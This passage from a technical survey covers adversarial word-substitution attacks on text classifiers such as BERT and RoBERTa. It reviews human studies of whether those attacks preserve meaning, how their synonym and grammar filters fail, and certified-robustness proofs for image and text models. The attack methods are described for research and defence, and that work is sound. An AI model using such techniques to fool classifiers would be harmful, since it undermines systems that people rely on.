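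Participants were more suspicious of texts they found unclear. They said that 87% of the adversarial texts they rated lowest for clarity had been altered, but only 26% of those they rated highest, which is not far above the 21% for ordinary texts. Readers apparently react to writing that doesn't make sense and mostly miss replacements that read well.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report two odd results that may come from mislabelled answers. In their results, people were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammar errors (44.6%) than of texts in which they saw none (73.0%). People also saw fewer errors in texts with more changed words, while an automatic grammar checker found more. But the researchers asked whether the text *respects* grammar rules, so "yes" means that it has no errors. If they counted "yes" as "has errors", both results reverse and become what one would expect.

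### Does changing fewer words help?

Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that texts with a larger share of changed words looked more suspicious to readers and had less clear meanings. But the share did not correlate significantly with whether readers gave a text its original label, or with how many of the changed words they found.

Changing more words may still harm the label. The study sorted texts into eight bands by the share of words changed, from up to 5% in the lowest to 35–40% in the highest. The lowest band had only 120 answers in the first part of the survey, between 9 and 16 for each attack. With 120 answers, a figure of 72% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so the test could easily miss a modest effect.

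The bands also contain different kinds of text. Every text in the study had fooled a classifier, and most attacks stop as soon as they succeed. A text of at most 50 words is in the lowest band only if changing one or two words was enough to fool the classifier, and those are plausibly the words that carry the sentiment, such as "hardly" in the example above. A text in the highest band may have had many words replaced that don't affect its sentiment. The comparison therefore suggests that readers may change the label even when the substitution rate is low, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone kept replacing words in the same text.

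### Setting the limits by human judgement

Morris and colleagues had earlier examined two published attacks, TextFooler and the genetic attack. They collected ten answers on each of 100 successful examples for every combination of attack and dataset. Workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated whether the changes preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed. These averages don't give the share of examples that kept their meaning.

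LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make, such as "they does" and "can't compares". The checker flagged "a" or "an" before a plural 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions.

In a separate test on short film reviews, workers read a shuffled mix of real and altered texts and tried to tell which were which. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Figures from Dyrmishi and colleagues imply an accuracy of about 69% for a different and larger set of attacks.

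Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set TextFooler's limits. They asked workers whether swapping one word for another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence, and used the answers to raise the minimum cosine similarity between word embeddings to 0.9. They then collected ratings of whole texts at several limits on sentence similarity and chose 0.98. They also rejected any replacement that made LanguageTool report a new error.

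| Texts | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, stricter limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | | | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | | | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The attack's success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. Workers' accuracy at spotting altered texts also fell, from 69.2% to 58.8%, but they could still detect some of these more careful changes.

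The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in the success rate. Removing it alone brought the rate back up to between 53% and 87%, while removing only the grammar check raised it by less than two percentage points.

These results are strong evidence that TextFooler's original success rates depended on poor replacements, but weaker evidence that BERT is robust, because a strict limit rejects good replacements along with bad ones. In one review, the original TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film" and flipped BERT's answer from negative to positive. The two phrases mean much the same, but the stricter version found no successful attack on that review. An attack that rewrote whole phrases might also succeed where replacing single words fails.

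### When people choose the words

If the algorithms choose clumsy words, people might do better. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to mislead RoBERTa, a classifier closely related to BERT, by replacing single words in IMDB reviews. The screen highlighted the words that most affected the model's prediction and showed the new prediction after each attempt. The crowdworkers had to make at least 15 attempts per review.

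Crowdworkers flipped the model's answer on 86% of reviews when they could use any words, but on only 49% when they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. The restriction may not explain the whole gap, because everyone did the unrestricted task first and worked on different reviews each time. Practice should have helped with the second task and tiredness should have hurt, especially as it took nearly two hours on average. Researchers with experience in language processing did even worse than the crowdworkers under the same restriction.

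Mozes and colleagues then had new participants rate the sentiment and naturalness of these texts and of the ones four algorithms produced from the same reviews. The third column of the table covers only successful attacks, and the fourth only those that also kept the sentiment.

| Who chose the words | Flipped the model's answer | Sentiment preserved | Fall in naturalness (5-point scale) | Average attempts per success |
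|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 11 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 293 |
| Particle swarm | 100% | 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 |

Participants changed the model's answer on about half the reviews, but only 58% of those edited reviews still had their original sentiment according to other readers. Roughly 28% of the reviews therefore yielded valid adversarial examples. The obvious way to make a model call a bad review good is to make the review less bad, and many participants probably did this despite the instruction.

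People needed far fewer attempts than the algorithms, but their surviving examples didn't read significantly more naturally than the algorithms' successful ones. Replacing single words may be a poor way to alter a text without damaging it, and Mozes and colleagues suggest looking at whole phrases. They also found that naturalness fell as the share of replaced words rose (a correlation of −0.31).

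### Why the attackers' own raters were kinder

Jin and colleagues, who designed TextFooler, reported much better results. They asked judges to score each altered text as similar to the original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average scores were 0.91 for short film reviews and 0.86 for SNLI. The ratings that Morris and colleagues collected for TextFooler on short film reviews average only 0.59 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On the same scale, the rating from Dyrmishi and colleagues across their three datasets is 0.49.

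The wording of the question could explain much of this. Morris and colleagues argue that people call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. By that standard, the two tablet instructions at the start are very similar. Highlighting the changes and asking whether they preserve the meaning directs judges' attention to the words that matter. The number of judges may also matter. A table in Dyrmishi and colleagues' paper lists two for the TextFooler evaluation and between three and six for most other attack papers that tested their results on people.

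Text length matters even when the raters and questions are the same. Meng and Wattenhofer took 100 original texts and 100 altered ones from each of two datasets and had five crowdworkers judge each text.

| | IMDB reviews | AG's News |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 258 words | 43 words |
| Words replaced | about 3% | about 15% |
| Original texts labelled correctly | 92% | 90% |
| Altered texts labelled correctly | 90% | 81% |
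| Similarity of the altered text to the original (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.29 |
| Similarity of the original to itself (1 to 5) | 4.13 | 4.96 |

The last row gives a baseline that few other studies include. People rated long reviews only 4.13 for similarity to an identical copy, presumably because they couldn't be sure they had compared every word. The altered reviews scored 0.73 below that baseline, while the altered news items scored 1.67 below theirs. Without the baseline, the two attacks would seem about equally damaging.

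A long review also repeats its opinion, so one bad replacement rarely changes the overall sentiment. In an example from Mozes and colleagues, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies" and the model's prediction switched to positive, but readers of the full review still gave it the lowest possible sentiment rating. This may be why BAE preserved the sentiment of 82% of full-length reviews in that study but kept the label of only 55% of the short texts that Dyrmishi and colleagues used. The short texts were also more heavily altered. BAE changed about 4% of the words in the long reviews, while the survey of short texts sampled across the whole range up to 40% of words changed.

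Some attack papers report that readers often disagree with the original label. Liu and colleagues asked five volunteers to label short film reviews altered by their own attack, HydraText, or by one of two rival attacks. The volunteers kept the original label for 77.8% of HydraText's examples, 66.7% of those from a particle-swarm attack and 63.0% of those from the other rival. The particle-swarm figure is close to the 63.5% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found independently.

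*Double Perturbation* (2021) searches for texts where a synonym swap flips a model's answer. It asked annotators to label the sentiment before and after the swap, and the label stayed the same for 85% of the original texts and 71% of the texts found by the search. The paper concludes that synonym swaps leave most examples unchanged, but the label changed more often in the texts that the search had identified as weaknesses of the model.

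Attacks do worst when each replacement is judged separately. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, combined human ratings of individual word substitutions with a probability calculation and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed do not preserve meaning. Requiring every replacement to be acceptable is a very strict standard. If 70% of replacements were acceptable, independently of one another, only 17% of texts with five replacements would pass. But a reader deciding only whether a review is favourable can ignore several bad words.

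In sentiment classification, a TextFooler example can preserve the label without preserving the meaning. A clumsy synonym rarely makes a film review ambiguous, but it could easily change the meaning of a contract or a prescription.

### What the filters let through

Attack designers use automatic filters because they can't ask people about every candidate word. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that the candidate lists already contain unsuitable words before any filtering. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but the PWWS attack combines those lists. "Recommend" can mean "speak well of" or "push for", so the candidates for replacing it in "I highly recommend it" include "urge", which fits only the second sense.

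Of 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in news items, only 20.2% were synonyms for the sense used in the text, while 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word. Counter-fitted embeddings were no better a source of synonyms. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours, an average of 0.22 were WordNet synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong one.

These counts are probably too strict. A program estimated which sense each text used, and Chiang and Lee treat a word as invalid if WordNet doesn't list it, although many unlisted words would fit. Still, the attacks depend heavily on filters to remove bad candidates, and each filter has its own weakness.

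- **Part of speech.** Opposites usually share a part of speech, so this filter lets them through. It also can't help with a noun that is simply wrong, as when TextFooler turned a "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike".
- **Sentence similarity.** TextFooler's sentence encoder compares only the changed word and the seven words on either side. Most of those words are identical in both versions, so the similarity can stay high when the one that differs reverses the meaning. Chiang and Lee found that neither word nor sentence similarity reliably excludes invalid replacements.
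- **Grammar.** Chiang and Lee also found that LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues it flagged errors in 17.7% of the adversarial texts, while participants said that the attacks had added errors to 40.6%.

Fluency is usually measured by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each word likely given the words before it. For a text of $N$ words it is

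$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A model that gave every word a probability of 1 in 100 would have a perplexity of 100. Liu and colleagues used the language model GPT-2 to measure average perplexities of 114 for IMDB reviews altered by HydraText, 132 for TextFooler and 175 for a genetic attack. Perplexity can detect a phrase like "a grates, lanky flick", but it doesn't compare the altered text with the original, so a sentence that says the opposite can score just as well.

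An attack can score well on one filter without preserving the meaning. On short film reviews, the particle-swarm attack raised the number of grammar errors by 1.2%, compared with 5.0% for TextFooler. But it also changed "a terrific date movie" to "a heavy date movie", and in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers gave its altered texts their original labels much less often than they did TextFooler's.

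Searching through many candidates makes these weaknesses worse. An attack looks for texts that fool the classifier and pass the filters, and a replacement that actually changes the sentiment is one of the easiest ways to change the classifier's prediction. If the filter wrongly accepts a few such replacements, the search will tend to find them. A filter can therefore be accurate on ordinary sentence pairs and still let through a large share of bad adversarial examples.

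The replacements in these studies came from word databases, embeddings, models of BERT's generation or people, so the failure rates may not apply to text rewritten by a current large language model. Such a model could avoid many of the crude errors, and it could also be used to check whether two texts mean the same thing. But if an attack keeps searching until a text passes this check, the texts that pass will again include a disproportionate share of the check's mistakes. The check's accuracy would have to be measured against readers' judgments on those texts, not only on ordinary paraphrases.

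## Which metrics allow a proof that no attack exists?

Researchers can prove that no attack exists under L2, L-infinity, L0, word substitutions from fixed synonym sets, and Levenshtein distance. Each of these defines exactly which altered inputs count. Most of the proofs cover much smaller changes than researchers allow when they test models with attacks.

A certificate is a proof about every altered input within the budget, including inputs that no attack has tried, whereas a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. The proof therefore requires a precisely defined budget, which rules out "every image that looks the same to a person."

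For a linear model, the proof takes one line. By the dual-norm rule from earlier, the attacker can lower the score by at most $\varepsilon \|w\|_q$, so the answer can't change while $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the score divided by $\|w\|_q$. If the weights are $(3, -2, 1)$ and the score is 1.5, no perturbation smaller than 0.25 in L-infinity, 0.40 in L2 or 0.5 in L1 can change the answer.

Such proofs are much harder for neural networks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, and that the running time of exact methods can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Most certificates are therefore conservative, meaning that the method either proves that no attack exists or gives no answer, which may happen even when the model is safe.

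Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. For a given model and budget, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best known attack.

### L2: a vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$ and build a new one from it. The new classifier makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs $f$ on all of them and returns the most common label. If $f$ gives the top label with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, no perturbation with an L2 size below $R$ can change the result:

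$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$.

The proof works because an attacker who shifts the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap and the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible $f$ has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. With two classes, the top label's probability then falls from $p_A$ to

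$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which again gives 0.64.

The radius is measured in L2 because the noise is Gaussian. Gaussian noise spreads equally in every direction, so only the L2 length of the shift matters. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius is the best possible, because for any larger perturbation, some classifier with the same two probabilities would change its prediction.

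The noise has to be much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a 32 by 32 colour image, noise of 0.5 per value has a typical L2 size of 28, about 43 times the radius of 0.64. A classifier that works with this much noise is less accurate on clean images. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. Accuracy without an attack was 67%, 57% and 44% respectively.

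Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples, and the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of about $3.2\sigma$.

### L2 without sampling

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, object that smoothing takes thousands of runs of the network per image and still leaves a small chance of a false certificate. They build networks whose output can't change quickly. A network has Lipschitz constant $K$ if its output never changes by more than $K$ times the L2 size of the perturbation. For a two-class model that answers by the sign of its score $f(x)$, no perturbation with L2 size smaller than $|f(x)|/K$ can change the answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues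 (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that such a certificate requires only one run of the network.

Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid $K$ for the whole network, but it is often too large to be useful. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give $K = 1{,}024$, even if the network stretches no real input by nearly that much. Hu and colleagues therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its L2 length, and combine them with other operations whose constant is 1. Like Gaussian noise, this technique suits L2, because a rotation preserves L2 length but not L1 or L-infinity size.

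Their largest CIFAR-10 network, trained with extra computer-generated images, classified 92.7% of clean images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at a radius of 36/255 (0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255 (0.42), both higher than the other Lipschitz networks in their comparison. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, a network with two billion parameters reached 22.4%, well below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues had reported for smoothing seven years earlier. Smoothing has also improved since 2019, partly because researchers now use diffusion models to remove the noise before classification.

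### Why smoothing is weak in L-infinity

An L2 certificate also gives an L-infinity certificate if we divide the radius by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of input values. For a 32 by 32 colour image, an L2 radius of 0.64 gives an L-infinity radius of 0.64/55.4 = 0.0116, or about 2.9/255. For a 224 by 224 colour image with the same noise and probabilities, the L-infinity radius is only 0.4/255.

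A different kind of noise might seem likely to do better, but several proofs published in 2020 largely rule this out. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider any symmetric, continuous noise that is independent for each value. For $p > 2$, they show that the largest certifiable radius satisfies

$$r_p \leq \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}\; n^{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{p}}} \left( \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - p_A}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}} \right)$$

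In L-infinity, the exponent of $n$ is one half. With the same numbers as before, the limit on the small image is 5.1/255, so no independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 could certify the usual budget of 8/255 at these probabilities.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption of independence. It proves that the noise variance must grow in proportion to $n$ to certify a fixed L-infinity radius, and that the L-infinity radius obtained by dividing the L2 radius by $\sqrt{n}$ is almost the best that smoothing can certify. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for many existing techniques at every $p$ above 2.

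Certifying 8/255 with Gaussian noise would take a standard deviation of 1.36 on the small image and 9.5 on the large one, though pixel values only run from 0 to 1. Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise eventually overwhelms the image, but Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 7 by 7 block of a 224 by 224 image gives a 32 by 32 image with a seventh of the noise's standard deviation. If the small version contains enough detail to classify, $\sigma$ could be seven times larger on the large image, and the L-infinity radius would stay at 2.9/255 instead of shrinking, which is still below 8/255.

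Sources disagree about whether L2 has the same problem. Kumar and colleagues find no such dependence on $n$ at $p = 2$, but *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a limit on the L2 radius with a factor of $1/\sqrt{n}$ and concludes that the radius shrinks as images grow. That limit also contains the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. With a fixed amount of Gaussian noise per value, this radius grows like $\sqrt{n}$ and cancels the factor of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the limit agrees with Kumar and colleagues' result.

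The results of 2020 apply to certificates that treat $f$ as a black box. A method that examines the network's weights can avoid them.

### L-infinity: passing a box through the network

Under an L-infinity budget, each input value has its own interval, from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$. Together the intervals form a box. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the subject of *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), calculates a box that must contain every possible output of the first layer, then does the same for the next layer, and so on. For a first layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, the new box has

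$$\text{centre} = Wx + b, \qquad \text{half-width} = |W|\,\varepsilon$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. After a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the method applies the same replacement to both ends of each interval.

An example network has two inputs, $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$. Its first layer computes $h_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 + x_2$, then applies a ReLU to each. The correct label's score minus the wrong label's score is $h_2 - h_1 - 0.3$, so the network classifies the input correctly as long as this difference is positive.

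| Quantity | No attack | Interval for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Interval for $\varepsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ after ReLU | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
| $h_2$ after ReLU | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Lead of the correct label | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.3 to 1.1 |
| True smallest lead | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

At a budget of 0.1, the lead can't fall below 0.1, which certifies that no attack exists. At 0.2, the interval includes negative numbers, so IBP can't rule out an attack, although none exists. The bound of −0.3 combines the smallest $h_2$ with the largest $h_1$. These can't occur together, because the first requires a low $x_1$ and the second a high one, but IBP doesn't account for this. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

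Boxes are a poor fit for L2. The smallest box around an L2 ball of radius 0.5 in 3,072 dimensions has corners at an L2 distance of 27.7, so IBP would have to rule out many attacks that the budget doesn't allow. (The first layer can use the dual norm to get exact L2 intervals, but the later layers still work with boxes.)

According to *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025), IBP applies to more kinds of network than convex relaxation, which replaces IBP's box with a shape that usually fits better. But the better-fitting shapes are worse for training, and Melis and colleagues cite evidence that these shapes make the training objective harder to optimise.

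The same paper explains why certified networks lag behind adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the attacks it finds, which is a lower bound on the worst loss, and the resulting networks are hard to verify. IBP training minimises an upper bound, which makes proofs easier but lowers ordinary accuracy. The best recent methods combine the two approaches. Melis and colleagues train a network to match the outputs of an adversarially trained teacher on attacked images while keeping its IBP bounds tight. They report the best certified accuracy on several L-infinity benchmarks.

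### L0: hiding most of the picture

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) adapts smoothing to L0 by hiding pixels instead of adding noise. Each copy of the image keeps only $k$ randomly chosen pixels out of $d$, and the final label is again a majority vote.

If the attacker alters $\rho$ pixels, a copy that keeps none of them is identical to a copy of the original image, and so gets the same label. The vote for any label can therefore change by at most the chance that a copy keeps at least one altered pixel:

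$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d - \rho}{k} \Big/ \binom{d}{k}$$

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If each copy keeps 45 and the attacker alters 8, $\Delta$ is about 0.38. A label with more than 88% of the vote will still have more than 50% after any such attack, so it must win. At 9 altered pixels $\Delta$ is 0.41, and the label would need more than 91%. A digit whose correct label gets 90% of the vote is therefore certified for 8 pixels but not for 9. (In practice, the method uses a lower confidence limit on the vote.)

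Keeping fewer pixels reduces $\Delta$ but makes the copies harder to recognise. With 45 pixels kept, $\Delta$ passes one half at 12 altered pixels, so even a perfect classifier of the copies couldn't be certified beyond 11. With 5 kept, the limit would be about 100, but accuracy on unaltered digits was only 32%.

| Images | Pixels kept | Accuracy without attack | Median certified pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
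| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 16 |

Misclassified images count as failures in these medians. The medians compare well with the attack results on undefended networks described earlier, where CornerSearch needed to change a median of 7 pixels on MNIST and 2 on CIFAR-10. But certified accuracy falls quickly as the number of altered pixels grows. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) reports that ablation's certified accuracy against any 25 altered pixels is at most 13.28% on CIFAR-10 and 7.58% on MNIST.

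Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier with the Pointwise Attack, which had to change a median of 31 pixels. The true median is therefore between 8 and 31, and a stronger attack would probably lower the upper figure. Researchers have since improved the lower one. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) describes a tighter certificate for ablation from 2022 and proposes a rival method, Box-NN.

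An ablation certificate covers pixel changes of any colour, however conspicuous, but it does not cover faint noise on every pixel, because every ablated copy would contain altered pixels.

### Words: bounding a synonym set

Two teams, led by Jia and by Huang, applied interval bound propagation to text in 2019. If an attacker may replace each word only with words from its synonym set, the method can enclose the embeddings of the word and its synonyms in a box. Suppose "good" has the embedding (0.6, 0.2) and its synonyms "great" and "fine" have (0.8, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5). The box then runs from 0.5 to 0.8 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.5 in the second.

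With one box per word, a single pass through the network covers every combination of replacements. For 20 words with five synonyms each, that is all $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ altered texts. However, the boxes also contain many points that match no word, such as (0.8, 0.5) in the example, and a certificate can fail because of one of these points.

The proof does not cover a synonym missing from the list, a misspelling, an extra word or a reordered sentence. It can also cover too much, because synonym sets contain many unsuitable words, as Chiang and Lee found. The proof then requires the model to give the same answer even when a substitution may have changed the sentence's meaning.

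Smoothing also works for text. One version repeatedly replaces each word with a random entry from its synonym set and takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions. If two words have synonym sets of five entries with four in common, swapping one word for the other can change a class's share of the vote by at most 20 percentage points, and two such swaps can change it by at most 36.

Another version masks most of the words, applying randomised ablation to words instead of pixels. It needs no synonym set because it covers replacement by any word. Longer texts are much easier to certify. Suppose the attacker changes two words and each masked copy keeps ten. In a 43-word news item, a copy has a 42% chance of keeping at least one changed word, so the winning label needs more than 92% of the vote. In a 215-word review, the chance is 9% and the label needs just over 59%. However, ten random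 words from a review that long may not reveal what the reviewer thought.

A certificate that covers every possible single-word replacement can have a drawback. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and the certificate would then guarantee that the model's prediction stays the same despite the reversal.

### Certificates for edit distance

Masking keeps every word in its place, so it can't handle an attacker who inserts a word, which shifts all the later ones. *RS-Del* (2023) solves this by deleting elements of the sequence at random and closing the gaps. If the deletions remove everything the attacker edited, random deletion could also have produced the remaining sequence from the original, wherever the edits were.

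Let $p$ be the probability of deleting each element and $\mu$ the share of the vote for the predicted label. After $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions, that share is at least

$$\mu - 1 + p^r$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.95$, the label keeps at least 54% of the vote after five edits and at least 48% after six. If it needs half the vote to win, the certificate covers a Levenshtein distance of five. *CERT-ED* (2024) gives a similar certificate for text classifiers and proves that the worst case consists entirely of substitutions.

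In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) avoid the sampling by calculating how much one edit can change the output of a convolutional network and training the network to keep this below a fixed limit, much as Hu and colleagues do for L2. Certified accuracy on AG's News, a set of short news items, was 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. Two edits are enough to make a couple of typing errors but to replace very few words with synonyms.

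### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

| Metric | Data | Budget | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues, 2026 |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues, 2026 |
| L2 | ImageNet | 1 | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues, 2026 |
| L2 | ImageNet | 1 | 37% | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 |
| L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 1.9/255 | 55.8% | Converted from the L2 result at 0.42 |
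| L0 | MNIST | 8 pixels | at least 50% | Levine and Feizi, 2019 |
| Levenshtein | AG's News | 1 edit | 38.80% | Abad Rocamora and colleagues, 2025 |
| Levenshtein | AG's News | 2 edits | 13.93% | Abad Rocamora and colleagues, 2025 |

The L-infinity row is a minimum calculated from the L2 certificate, so a method designed for L-infinity may do better. However, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes converting from L2 as a way to get the best certified L-infinity results.

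Accuracy under attack is much higher than certified accuracy. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 87.28% accuracy under L2 attacks of size 0.5, compared with a certified accuracy of 55.8% at the smaller budget of 0.42. Under L-infinity, the leading model has 73.71% accuracy at 8/255, about four times the budget in the table. These gaps have two causes that are hard to separate. The attacks may miss some adversarial examples, and the certified networks have to be simpler or smoother than the best uncertified ones.

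Proofs for text can't be compared fairly with the attacks described earlier. On AG's News, for example, BERT-Attack changed far more of each text than two edits would.

### Did provability decide the choice of metric?

L-infinity was already the most common choice for images by 2018. Randomised smoothing for ImageNet, which favours L2, came later, so ease of proof mostly doesn't explain how metrics for images were chosen. It better explains why L2 has remained in use despite Goodfellow's objections.

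In research on certificates, the method of proof often determines the metric. Hu and colleagues consider only L2, where orthogonal layers work well, and Melis and colleagues consider only L-infinity, which they call standard for certified training. The budget also depends on the method. An L2 radius of 36/255 is common for Lipschitz networks, less than a third of the RobustBench budget.

In text, attackers were counting changed words and using synonym sets before there were certificates for either. Researchers later used both rules in proofs. The attackers' other filters, such as sentence-similarity scores, are harder to include because the score comes from a second neural network, and a proof would have to cover the behaviour of both networks.

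## Should an attack have to be imperceptible at all?

An attack usually doesn't have to be imperceptible, because few real attackers need their changes to go unnoticed. A budget can still let researchers grade a model's answers automatically, or serve as a minimum test that any safe model should pass. These uses call for budgets of different sizes, and for some attackers no distance describes what they can do.

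Carlini and Wagner wrote that "no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity" and declined to choose between the norms. But their paper relies on earlier work that treats Lp norms as reasonable approximations of human perception. How good the approximation needs to be depends on whether the budget is meant to capture perception.

### A budget as a way to reuse labels

Goodfellow thinks it doesn't, and he calls it a common misconception that the aim is to keep perturbations imperceptible. In his view, a perturbation budget lets researchers reuse the original image's label, which avoids the slow and expensive work of asking people about every altered image. He therefore thinks the budget should be as large as it can be without changing the class, because a larger budget tests the model on more of the possible images. If he could label every possible input, he would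 test models on all of them.

Suppose people start to notice noise in a photograph of a horse at 4/255 but can still name the animal at 16/255. The budget must stay below 4/255 if the changes have to be invisible, but it can be 16/255 if they only have to keep the animal recognizable, because a model that classifies the visibly grainy photograph as a truck is still wrong.

Goodfellow doesn't claim this describes a real attack. He calls norm budgets a toy game and compares them to biologists' fruit flies, which are useful for basic research but not a practical problem. He had hoped a simple solution to the toy game would also work on inputs that nobody can label automatically. By 2018 he was disappointed, because the best defences came from training directly on the test measure and didn't work outside the budget. Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifier, which resisted L-infinity attacks but not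 L1 attacks, is a later example of the same problem.

### Attackers who don't need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, looked for a real product or system where an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. A subtle change might be easier to deny or go unnoticed for longer. But an attacker who can't find one can make a more obvious change or start from a different image.

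Papers on small perturbations often mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since some blow over in the wind. Carlini and colleagues add that attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

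Image spam is a more realistic case, because the attackers already exist and make money from it. The spammer composes a picture from scratch to get an advertisement past a filter, so there is no original $x$ and no distance $D(x, x')$ to limit. The only constraint is that people must be able to read the advertisement.

In Gilmer and colleagues' third scenario, someone tries to upload humiliating photographs of another person to a social network that automatically blocks such pictures. The altered picture must still clearly show that person, but it can look altered. To imitate this, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. They kept the digit readable by leaving every pixel within two steps of a bright one unchanged, and they changed the rest of the background freely. The classifier got every altered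 digit wrong. Another attack drew a line across the image at a random angle, without using the classifier's weights or training data, and needed a median of six tries to find an error.

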